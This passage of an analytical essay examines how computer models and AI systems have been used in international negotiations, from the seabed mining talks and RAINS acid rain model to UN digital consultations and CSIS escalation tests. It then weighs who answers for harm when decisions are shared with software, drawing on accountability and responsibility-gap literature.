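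A model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave them one. Lance Antrim, who helped to build it, recounts its history in a volume edited by Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. The model began as part of a graduate thesis on how regulation affects mining companies' investment decisions, when its calculations were done by hand and took more than a day. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then paid MIT to expand the model and put it on a computer. Users entered assumptions about the ore, equipment, metal prices and taxes, and the model calculated the internal rate of return, which is roughly the yearly percentage the investment would earn over its life.

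At first only the US delegation used the model. James Sebenius, an economist at the US Commerce Department who worked on the financial talks, received a draft and saw that it could be used to compare complicated tax proposals, and the delegation used it to test different royalty rates. By late 1978 developed and developing countries had made proposals that seemed incompatible, and Tommy Koh of Singapore, who led the negotiations on finance, was looking for a way to make progress. The head of the US delegation recommended letting the whole conference use the model, and MIT and NOAA agreed.

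Delegates had reason to distrust a model that the US government had paid for. MIT's team therefore spent a Saturday explaining it and answering questions, at a workshop that a group of church organisations hosted away from UN premises. European mining companies criticised the model there. According to Antrim, their criticism and the team's replies helped convince developing countries that it was not biased against them. Also at the workshop, Ambassador Evensen of Norway asked MIT to test his proposal, and said he would use the results to revise it. From then on, any delegation could read the report on the model's assumptions, question the team or ask it to adapt the program.

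#### A bargain between people with different forecasts

In 1979 Koh proposed a compromise with several parts. A company would pay an application fee and a minimum annual payment. It would also pay a royalty of 2% on its sales, rising to 4% once it had recovered its investment with interest, and a share of its mining profits that rose with profitability from 35% to as much as 70%. MIT tested the proposal on six economic scenarios, from barely profitable mines to very profitable ones. The results for two of them were:

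| | A weak mine | The strongest mine |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments to the Authority | $429 million | $1,964 million |
| Rate of return before payments | 9.8% | 26.6% |
| Rate of return after payments | 8.6% | 23.9% |

Developing countries were confident that mines would be highly profitable, while industrialised countries worried about marginal ones. A charge that varies with profit lets both sides gain from this disagreement. Suppose the mining companies think the weak mine has an 80% chance and the strong one 20%, and developing countries think the reverse. The companies then expect to pay 0.8 × 429 + 0.2 × 1,964 = $736 million. Developing countries expect the Authority to receive 0.2 × 429 + 0.8 × 1,964 = $1,657 million. Both would prefer this to a fixed charge of $1 billion, and neither has to persuade the other about future metal prices.

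Sebenius's *The computer as mediator* (1981) examines four cases in which models were used in complex policy negotiations. It says that a model can help parties use their differences. A model can also help them abandon entrenched positions, because they can be "convinced" by the analysis without conceding to an opponent. A delegate could tell her government that she changed position because of something she had learned, which is easier to defend at home than a retreat.

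#### How much the model changed

There is some direct evidence that the model influenced the negotiations. Evensen asked for an analysis of his proposal and promised to revise it in light of the results. In 1979 the US delegation ran 14 scenarios and used them to argue that the charges then under discussion fell too heavily on weak mines, and the final terms were more closely tied to profit. The timing is also consistent with influence. More than a dozen proposals appeared between 1977 and 1979, and the first ones were very far apart. Industrialised countries began to soften their position in early 1978, when the US delegation was working with MIT. Developing countries' resistance to the compromise proposals weakened as delegates studied the model.

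But positions converge in most successful negotiations, with or without a computer. The conference's draft treaty had 320 articles, and delegates presumably settled most of them without a model. Koh's skill may have mattered more than the software. The main witnesses were also participants, since Sebenius became a consultant to the MIT group and Antrim helped build the model. On this evidence, the model probably shaped the terms and may have brought agreement sooner, but it is impossible to tell whether the talks on finance would have failed without it.

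Several other economic models were available to the conference, and Antrim acknowledges that MIT's was chosen partly by chance, because a few people had taken an interest in it. He thinks it then succeeded because it was detailed, technically credible and easy for the team to adapt, and because all parties could use it and trust the people who ran it.

Even this relatively open model was partly used in private. Former MIT team members who had joined the US delegation ran a compact version on an Apple II computer. Koh's experts asked them to test many possible compromises and, by agreement with the US delegation, only Koh's group received the results. The conference later saw MIT's analysis of the recommended compromise. Delegates could therefore question how the model worked, but they were less able to ask whether a rejected compromise would have suited them better.

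Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible for seabed mining, complained in 1978 that delegates were being dragged into adopting models. Antrim reports this as part of a wider worry that model builders were becoming more important and negotiators less so. He adds that a model might not only evaluate proposals but also select the best one, using criteria that only its builders know.

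#### An election outside the model

In March 1981, delegates from 158 nations met in New York expecting to finish the treaty. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981) reports that a week earlier the new Reagan administration had announced that it would not conclude the talks until it had reviewed the whole text. A few days after the announcement, it dismissed its acting chief negotiator. The United States voted against the treaty the following year.

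After its review, the administration wanted a long list of changes, but none to the financial terms. Antrim regards this as perhaps the greatest tribute to the negotiations on finance. It may also mean that the administration objected to things no calculation of profits could settle. Sebenius observes that when negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash, the kind of rationality a model offers may be irrelevant. In Putnam's terms, the model had helped to find a deal inside the American win-set, which an election then changed.

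### A target for acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other gases dissolve in clouds. The wind carries it across borders, so one country's power stations can kill the fish in another's lakes. In 1985, European governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by a flat 30% each, and in the early 1990s they were planning to raise this to 60%. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how the governments adopted a different approach with the help of a computer model called RAINS.

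The model came from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna funded by scientific organisations in both East and West, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. RAINS estimates each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, then calculates where the wind will carry the pollution. It then compares the sulphur that falls on an area with the area's critical load. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly amount that is unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. Critical loads differ widely because soil from limestone can neutralise much more acid than soil from granite.

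Users could ask what a given policy would do, or set an environmental target and have the model search for the cheapest way to reach it. A small example shows why the second use was politically awkward. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A region of sensitive lakes receives 80% of A's emissions and 20% of B's, and this total must fall by 40 units. Each unit that either country cuts costs €1 million. If both cut 40 units, the lakes receive 32 + 8 = 40 units less, at a total cost of €80 million. If A alone cuts 50 units, the lakes also receive 40 units less, and the total cost is only €50 million. But A then pays €50 million instead of €40 million, and B pays nothing.

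The model can find the cheaper plan, but the negotiators still have to persuade A to accept it. Flat cuts look fair, and Hordijk and Amann describe the move to unequal ones as "a long bridge to cross" for negotiators and their governments.

#### From a scenario to a treaty

In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one of them, sulphur would exceed the critical load in 7% of ecosystems, down from 30% in 1990. According to Hordijk and Amann, this scenario and its implications for each country became, with minor changes, the basis of the sulphur protocol that 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994.

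This case shows the clearest link of any here between a computer's output and the content of an international agreement. The scenario existed before the treaty, so anyone with both documents can see what changed, much as one can compare a system's draft with the text handed over. The case also shows fairly precisely how the work was divided. The negotiators requested the scenarios and chose the level of protection. The model's calculations then largely determined how much each country would have to cut, except where governments insisted on changes. A minister who announced the 7% target at home might have had little idea how the model had arrived at her country's figure.

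Governments did have ways to check RAINS. IIASA reviewed the input data with individual countries and made information about the model freely available. Officials could learn to use it in a few hours. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* describes a "level playing field" on which all parties had the same information. The reviews probably also protected governments from one another, because a country could have reduced its share of the cuts by exaggerating the cost of cleaning up its power stations.

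#### What the developers claim

The best account of RAINS's influence comes from Hordijk and Amann, who have the most reason to think well of the model. Hordijk led the project that developed it in the mid-1980s, and Amann took charge of the work in 1991. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* goes further and claims, though no evidence could establish it, that a later agreement covering several pollutants "could not have been negotiated" without such a model.

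At least part of the success has other explanations. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments took the first step against acid rain in 1985, and reached the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, without an integrated model. But a flat percentage cut requires far less calculation than a plan that assigns a different cut to each of 33 countries. The more modest claim that RAINS made a particular kind of agreement practical is therefore more convincing.

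Critical loads may deserve some of the credit too. AirClim says that maps of them played an important role in the 1994 negotiations, and such maps could have made the case for unequal cuts without a model to calculate costs. The agreement's effect is also hard to measure. Hordijk and Amann put the saving over flat cuts at several billion euros a year, but any such figure depends on estimates of what flat cuts would have cost. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60% over two decades. The same article compares emissions with what growing energy use would have produced, and attributes part of that reduction to changes in energy sources and technology rather than to filters and similar equipment.

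RAINS and its successor, GAINS, have since become part of the institution that uses them. According to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, the institute is now the convention's designated modelling centre and regularly prepares reports for its negotiations. Governments used GAINS to explore emission limits when they revised the multi-pollutant agreement in 2012. By then, a government that disliked the model's approach would have had to challenge the convention's own modelling centre.

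### Consulting Yemenis online

MIT's model and RAINS calculated physical and financial consequences, but the UN has used software in peace talks to find out what people think. In 2020, the office of the UN envoy for Yemen and the UN's Innovation Cell consulted hundreds of Yemeni civil society representatives online about a nationwide ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian needs. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, call it the first digital consultation of its kind to use AI. Participants answered anonymously through Remesh, a private company's tool.

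The envoy's office also took part in the project that analysed notes from its meetings with the warring parties. Hirblinger describes the steps in both kinds of exercise. The description of the focus groups is based partly on the documentation of a prototype.

| Step | Online focus groups | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mediation team writes the questions | Note-takers record the meetings by hand |
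| 2 | Participants type their answers | The mediation team names the main topics |
| 3 | Participants vote on some of each other's answers | Data scientists choose tools, set parameters and try out queries |
| 4 | Software processes the language and estimates support for each answer | Software sorts the text by topic and estimates how far apart the parties are |
| 5 | Moderators review the results and plan the next round | The project team interprets the resulting charts and repeats earlier steps |

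The software works mainly in the fourth step, where people would find it hard to check. Suppose 300 participants each give one answer. A complete record of who agrees with which answer would require about 300 × 300 = 90,000 judgements. If each person votes on 20 answers, the moderators have 6,000 judgements, or about 7% of the total, and the software estimates the rest from patterns in the votes. This is a reasonable way to consult many people quickly, but when the moderators read that 64% support an answer, most of those supporters have never seen it and the software has estimated their support.

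People on the mediator's side choose the questions and review the results. Under these steps, the warring parties have no role in checking the analysis, whereas governments in the acid rain talks could dispute the data about their own power stations. This may be unavoidable when the notes are confidential, but a party could object to where the software placed it on a chart only if the mediator decided to show it the chart.

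#### Use without a documented effect

The use of the software is well documented, but its effect on the talks is not. Wählisch and Kufus, who both used to work at the UN, write that the consultation informed the UN's mediation strategies, which could be true even if mediators read a summary and changed nothing. Hirblinger describes how people and software produced the analysis, but does not trace any clause or concession to it.

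In 2020 the UN mission in Libya held a similar digital dialogue with more than 1,000 young people, according to The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age*. Wählisch and Kufus report that participants in the Libyan dialogues called for an end to foreign intervention and for unified national institutions. An experienced mediator could probably have guessed both demands, but the results would let her tell the parties that they came from a large number of Libyans rather than from her, which might make them harder to dismiss.

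That argument depends on a representative sample. People without a phone, electricity or a safe place to type do not appear in the results, and governments sometimes shut down the internet during a war, as in Ethiopia's Tigray region. A method of estimating votes cannot recover the opinions of people who never connected. Wählisch and Kufus recommend combining software with human facilitation for reasons like these. The Finnish peace organisation CMI has since run digital dialogues in Sudan and Yemen, whose participants included women's groups and young people.

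#### Why mediators hesitate

In November 2025, The Global Observatory still described peacemaking as "largely analog". Some of the reasons have little to do with software quality. *Peacemaking and new technologies* (Jenny, Greenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue guide that draws on interviews with mediators, concludes that mediation still depends above all on trust between the mediator and the parties. Several mediators said it was often realistic simply to accept that governments might be monitoring their communications. Removing the threat completely would require them to stop carrying digital devices.

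The guide is older than today's chatbots, but the problem it describes has probably become worse. A mediator who uploads 400 pages of private notes to get a three-page summary risks much more than one who sends a careless text message. If a party learned that its confidences had passed through a company's servers, it might tell the mediator less, which would make later summaries less complete.

### A tool for the war in Ukraine

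KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a May 2025 report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes Strategic Headwinds, an interactive AI program to help shape negotiations to end the war in Ukraine. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built it by training an AI model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's negotiating position. The model looks for areas of agreement that could lead towards a ceasefire. The Pentagon's AI office funds the lab's experiments with language models.

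Besides the risk of taking published bluffs at face value, the design is limited because a collection of peace treaties leaves out every negotiation that ended without one. Suppose a security clause appears in 30 of 300 treaties. The model can't determine from this whether the clause helped in those 30 cases, or whether it also caused 60 other negotiations to fail.

The lab's director, Benjamin Jensen, told NPR how his colleagues had built the tool, but NPR did not report that any Russian, Ukrainian or American negotiator had used it. Its coverage therefore does not show that the tool influenced the talks as intended. Jensen said the use of AI in foreign policy decisions was still in its infancy.

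#### Models that recommend force more or less often

The lab has produced more useful evidence about the models. It asked eight language models tens of thousands of questions about situations such as crises in which countries could attack each other or keep the peace. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemini favoured escalation much more often, in up to 45% of scenarios.

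If both figures measure the same kind of choice, the models at the two extremes must have given different advice in at least 45 − 17 = 28% of the scenarios. A foreign ministry that changed vendors to save money could therefore change the advice its diplomats receive on war and peace, even if its instructions and its cabinet's policy stayed the same. This is a more serious example of the trained dispositions that Park found in business dilemmas.

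The advice also depended on the nationality of the imaginary diplomat receiving it. The models tended to recommend more escalation to diplomats from the United States, Britain or France, and de-escalation to those from Russia or China. If both sides in a crisis consulted the same model, it might advise one government to stand firm and the other to back down, and they could not easily discover this because they would have to show each other the advice they had received.

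These percentages are not a sound basis for choosing a vendor today, because the companies have replaced the models the lab tested and newer ones may behave differently. Pozniak and Sania also object that multiple-choice tests, including the lab's, don't capture how open-ended real negotiations are. Stefan Heumann of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung questioned the labels. The Munich agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany, would have counted as de-escalation at the time, but it led to catastrophe. A model that recommends force less often may be more cautious, or worse at predicting when concessions will invite an attack.

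The need to test each model seems likely to last. Yasir Atalan of CSIS concluded that governments cannot use models off the shelf and have to align them with their own approach. If a government follows this advice, its officials partly shape whatever the model later recommends. The model also becomes less suitable for a mediator, whom both sides need to regard as impartial.

Some failures were easier to notice than others. When researchers asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, which a diplomat would take to mean countering Russian or Chinese power, it wrote about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Nobody would act on that answer, but an analysis based on a slightly wrong meaning of "security guarantee" would be more dangerous because it would look normal.

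### What foreign ministries reveal

Foreign ministries already use AI for routine work such as writing speeches, according to KIOS. The US State and Defense Departments are experimenting with their own systems, and Britain has explored using AI to plan negotiation scenarios. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects diplomats to rehearse crises with programs that imitate leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. He thinks AI systems might eventually begin a negotiation themselves and leave people to finish it.

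Such an imitation can only be as good as the information behind it, and some countries publish much more than others. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, considers this a significant advantage for America's adversaries, who can train systems on plentiful open US material while releasing little about themselves. A program that imitates an American negotiator may therefore be more accurate than one that imitates a North Korean. A diplomat using the North Korean version might not notice its inaccuracies, since it would answer just as fluently.

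Outsiders know very little about how well these systems work. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 research papers and found 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used games such as Diplomacy, and the other five covered real-world subjects. The search relied mostly on titles and abstracts, and ministries may have run evaluations that they keep secret. As Pozniak and Sania point out, governments do not want adversaries to know which tasks they give to AI, and its suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about failures. Outsiders are therefore likely to know least about the most consequential systems.

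Secrecy makes it hard to conclude anything from the lack of documented cases. Diplomats may rarely use AI for important decisions, or they may use it often and have no reason to say so. Negotiators who volunteer the information are a new kind of source.

### A Russian envoy describes his instructions to a machine

In late November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of President Putin who has negotiated with American officials over Ukraine, told a conference held by the Russian bank Sberbank that AI certainly helps to prepare negotiations. The Romanian news site Gândul reported his remarks, citing the Russian state agency TASS. He said a person can ask AI for ideas about what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how the agreement could better reflect Russia's position, argue more strongly for Russia's concerns and address them.

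Reports disagree about whether Dmitriev was describing his own practice. The Azerbaijani site Minval reports that he did not specify whether he had used Russian AI models to prepare for talks. The Ukrainian outlet TSN's *Спецпосланник Путина раскрыл, как использует ИИ для соглашений и переговоров* ("Putin's special envoy revealed how he uses AI for agreements and negotiations") reports that he said he uses AI both to prepare and to draft. TSN relied on the independent Russian outlet Important Stories. The quoted words fit either version, because "you can ask it" may describe a habit or be a sales pitch. He was speaking at a technology conference, where he also promoted Russian models as a route to geopolitical breakthroughs.

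He did not say that anyone had used AI in the talks on Ukraine. Gândul recalls that the United States had outlined a 28-point peace plan a year earlier, and that Reuters had reported that the plan was based on a document Russians wrote and passed to American officials. European and Ukrainian leaders reacted strongly because the document favoured Moscow's demands. If the Reuters account is right, it shows the power of a first draft, but it is not evidence that a machine wrote that draft.

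Dmitriev's statement still suggests how a negotiator might divide the work with a machine. He describes a person supplying some material, the machine proposing an agreement, and the person then asking for it to lean further in one direction. The person may let the machine decide which of Russia's concerns to include and how to meet them. Minval and TSN both report that Dmitriev stressed the need to check the results. How much control this leaves the negotiator would depend on whether he compares the draft with his own idea of a good agreement or only looks for mistakes.

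### A shared model and a private adviser

The best evidence of influence comes from the seabed and acid rain talks, where all sides could examine the model. This may be partly because an open model leaves more records, such as published reports, named requests and angry letters from mining companies. A private adviser may leave nothing that outsiders can read, so the weaker evidence doesn't show that private advisers have less influence.

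Whether all sides can use a model affects what its output can achieve. While only the US delegation had MIT's model, a result in favour of lower charges would have looked like one more American argument. Once delegates from developing countries could change the metal prices and see the result for themselves, they could cite the same number. Sebenius found that models help as mediators when they appear independent and credible. A model that advises only one side cannot appear independent to the other, however accurate it is.

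Openness also changes who has a reason to correct mistakes. If RAINS had overestimated the sulphur from Polish power stations, Polish officials would have had a strong incentive to find the error and could have raised it in a data review. In the ceasefire case, the government's system estimates that the movement will insist on a withdrawal of 22 kilometres, when it would settle for 15. Only the movement's negotiators could recognise the error, but they never see the estimate. If they did, they would keep quiet, because the error works in their favour.

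But some questions cannot go into a shared model. The two sides could jointly calculate how much of the port remains within range of guns that have moved back 15, 20 or 25 kilometres, because neither would lose by knowing the answer. The shortest withdrawal the movement would accept is different, because once the movement knew how its answer would be used, it would have a reason to say 25 even if it would accept less. MIT's model avoided this problem because it calculated the profits of a mine, and each delegation kept private the worst terms it would sign.

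A language model is also harder for delegates to share in the way they shared MIT's model. MIT published its assumptions and the structure of its calculation, so an engineer who disliked the rate of return could trace it back to the price of nickel. Jensen said it was really difficult to know why the language models his lab tested produced a particular answer. Two parties could agree on the documents a language model reads and the question it receives, and each could run it as often as it liked, but they would still have no chain of calculations to argue about. Even with an open model, a small delegation without its own specialists might be unable to trace a result, and would have to trust whoever explained the model.

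If each side uses a private adviser, their drafts may diverge. Suppose both teams in the ceasefire talks start from a withdrawal of 20 kilometres, and each asks its own system to make the text reflect its position better. The government's new version has 17 kilometres and four new arguments, and the movement's has 23 kilometres and five new arguments. The negotiators now have to close a six-kilometre gap that did not exist before. The new arguments might help them if they reveal what each side fears, such as an attack during the withdrawal, but they might also make each team more certain that the other is being unreasonable.

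## Who answers for a decision that was shared?

Suppose the two sides in the ceasefire talks agree on an artillery withdrawal of 20 kilometres, and the government's cabinet approves the text. Nine days after the signing, the artillery has moved but the monitors have not arrived. The movement's fighters attack a town, and 400 people die. The artillery could have protected the town from 15 kilometres back but cannot reach it from 20.

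An inquiry finds three mistakes in the system's work. The system estimated that the movement would insist on 22 kilometres, although a defector now says it would have settled for 15. Its summary left out the commander's remark about monitors from a neighbouring country, who could have been in place within two days. Its draft had the withdrawal start at signature rather than when the monitors arrived. Nobody changed the clause, and the negotiator approved the text. The relatives of the dead want to know whom to blame, while parliament mainly wants to know how it happened.

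### Explaining oneself to someone who can object

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the actor's superior. The actor has to explain and justify what she did, and the forum can question her and pass judgement. She may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens thinks that without possible consequences, she is only supplying information. By this definition, publishing the system's logs would make the talks more transparent but would not hold anyone to account unless a particular body examined the logs and called someone in to explain their conduct. A harmful outcome leaves an accountability gap if no forum can fairly or practically make anyone answer for it.

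The system cannot fill such a gap. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that blame can fall only on moral agents, meaning actors who can deliberate, reflect on their reasons and act accordingly. She counts individual people and some organisations, including states, as moral agents, but regards current AI systems as tools of their users. A language model could write parliament an apology, but this would not make it answerable for the town. Erskine warns that people who mistake today's machines for moral agents will misplace responsibility in war.

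Several forums may demand an explanation, and Bovens notes that they apply different standards. Parliament would ask whether the concession was wise, a court whether anyone broke the law, and an audit office whether the ministry had tested what it bought. The negotiator stayed within her limit of 25 kilometres, which is a good answer in court but may not persuade parliament that the concession was wise.

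### When nobody could have foreseen the mistake

In an influential paper, *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that AI can leave nobody to blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through operating instructions, which may be unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

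Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so the failure was not simply a defect. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be justly held responsible for them.

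His argument fits the ceasefire case only partly. He was writing about machines that act without human intervention, whereas the negotiator approved the text. In a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer, he rejects the idea of having an expert check each result and take responsibility for it, because clinics would use the software precisely where they have no expert. The ministry did have an expert. But if it had dismissed the negotiator's analysts because the software was so good, and then left her twenty minutes to read, her position would have been close to the clinic's.

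People can also foresee a kind of mistake without being able to predict a particular instance of it. Suppose the supplier's tests had shown that the system's summaries omit an important remark in 20% of negotiations. The chance of at least one such omission in ten negotiations would then be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The ministry could have known that the system would omit an important remark before long, even though nobody could have known it would be this commander's. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without a proper warning of its dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it would probably be the main issue in an inquiry into bad advice.

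### When too many people contributed

The inquiry may have more trouble with the number of people involved. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", a term he takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. So many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. People follow rules they did not write and leave before their own rules take effect, so an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The official who accepted equal weights for the scores eight months before the talks made a decision of this kind.

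Counting causes does not help much in dividing responsibility. The town would have survived if the guns had stopped at 15 kilometres, if the neighbouring country's monitors had come, or if the withdrawal had waited for monitors to arrive. Each mistake was necessary for the disaster, so nobody can claim to have caused only a third of it. If a general had also moved the garrison away, and losing either the guns or the garrison had been enough for the town to fall, the general and the negotiator could each truthfully say that it would have fallen anyway.

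Bovens lists four ways for a forum to choose who answers. Applied to the ceasefire, they give very different results:

| Approach | Who would answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The ministry or the state as a body | No individual has to explain his or her own part |
| Hierarchical | The minister, who then questions her officials | She may never have heard of the summary |
| Collective | Any member of the team, for all of it | An interpreter could take the blame for the draft |
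| Individual | Each person, for his or her own part | Someone has to reconstruct who did what |

Bovens considers the individual approach much fairer than the hierarchical and collective ones, and thinks the collective one suits only special cases, such as small cabinets. But the individual approach depends most on records. If the ministry did not keep the first estimates, the settings and the successive drafts, the inquiry will be tempted to use one of the other two.

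### When the nearest person takes the blame

A forum that is short of time or evidence may hold responsible whoever stood closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over it.

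#### Air France Flight 447

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Pilots fly the Airbus A330 through a computer that normally overrides any action that would take the plane outside safe limits. During the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that measurement, so the pilots had to take control without the computer's usual protections.

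One of the two junior pilots pulled his control stick back, probably in panic, and the nose rose. A synthetic voice announced a stall, meaning the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. This pilot kept pulling back while his colleague pushed forward, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

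The angle eventually reached 41 degrees, compared with a normal angle of about 3. The computer treated a reading that extreme as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news outlets focused on the pilots. One typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

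Elish writes that the crew should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and skills decline when automation takes over. The certification rules made their position worse, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, under these rules only the pilot can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

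#### From the cockpit to the ministry

The ministry's arrangement has a similar structure. The system supplies analysis, the negotiator makes the final decision, and the supplier's contract probably describes the output as advice. Under such a contract, the software has worked if it displays a score of 74 in the specified format, and any failure must belong to the person who accepted the score.

Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so we cannot tell from her argument how often operators take more blame than they deserve. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed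 unfairly when the public learns of a disaster before anyone has investigated it, as would happen with the town.

A milder version of the problem exists in ordinary workplaces. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decisions and answered for them. The bank staff had to explain loan refusals that they had not made and did not fully understand. They could do little to correct a refusal, even when the customer's bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster. A recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation, but said that choosing something else felt like "the decision that needs defending".

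Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common each arrangement is, but they show how a negotiator's position might change. She starts out like the doctors. If her ministry comes to expect the highest-scoring package, she becomes more like the recruiting director, although her formal authority stays the same.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people who speak of a single responsibility gap are mixing up at least four. The table applies their distinctions to the ceasefire.

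| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The official who accepted the default weights had no reason to expect harm |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own reasons to each other | The negotiator cannot tell a colleague why she believed in 22 kilometres |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a forum | The supplier refuses to tell the minister how the estimate came about, so she cannot tell parliament |
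| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | The ministry and the supplier each assumed that the other had tested the summaries |

Matthias was concerned with the first of these. Many hands can contribute to all four, and a moral crumple zone may hide any of them, because the public may stop asking questions once it has found someone to blame. Dismissing the negotiator would not give parliament an explanation. Perfect explanations of the software's scores might help her answer for them, but they wouldn't make anyone test the summaries.

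The gap in public accountability depends heavily on who does the work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private companies, which are not politically accountable and may refuse to disclose how their products work. In the ceasefire case, an engineer at the supplier decided that the shortlist would contain three packages. Diplomats used to decide how many options a minister or ambassador saw, and parliament could at least question their minister about it.

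### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people's ordinary ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to deal with harm caused through AI. Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), doubts that anyone has clearly shown when these gaps arise or why they would be so bad.

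Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that gaps in culpability exist but deny that they are new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would accept such gaps for AI if its use reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and keeps failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because there is no agreement on what reasonable care means for AI, as there broadly is among engineers for bridges. If nobody had set a standard for omitted remarks, the ministry that bought the ceasefire system could hardly claim to have met one.

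Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), goes further and welcomes some gaps. He argues that some choices wrong somebody whatever one does, and that a machine could take over the heavy burden of making them. Suppose the movement will release 40 of 60 prisoners and asks the government to say which. An official who left the choice to software might feel relieved, but the families of the other 20 would still want a reason, and someone in the ministry would still have chosen the criteria. The official's relief would be real, though much of it may come from not looking closely at who set up the software.

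Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect part of this disagreement to a dispute, older than AI, over what place attitudes such as resentment should have in a theory of responsibility. Someone who thinks being responsible means deserving resentment will probably find more gaps than someone who thinks it means owing an explanation. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Some such division seems useful, because being unable to find out who was in control is a different problem from finding out that the wrong person was.

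Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take nearly the opposite view to the sceptics. They argue that responsibility arises from the relations between actors, human or digital, rather than belonging to each actor separately. Their example is a boy with a compulsion to wash his hands, whose family may join a trial of a wristband that detects stress. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians and on signal processing that they only partly understand.

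This describes the therapists' situation well and is a good reason to examine whole arrangements rather than look for one culprit. It is less useful to a forum, which has to question somebody. The relatives of the dead would learn little from hearing that responsibility had arisen within a network. Kropp and Renner distinguish accountability, which concerns what an agent has already done, from responsibility, which concerns what people ought to do in future. Their view seems more useful for responsibility, and so for organising the next negotiation.

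### From the negotiator to the model's developer

The dispute becomes easier to judge if one asks what each participant in the ceasefire knew and could have done.

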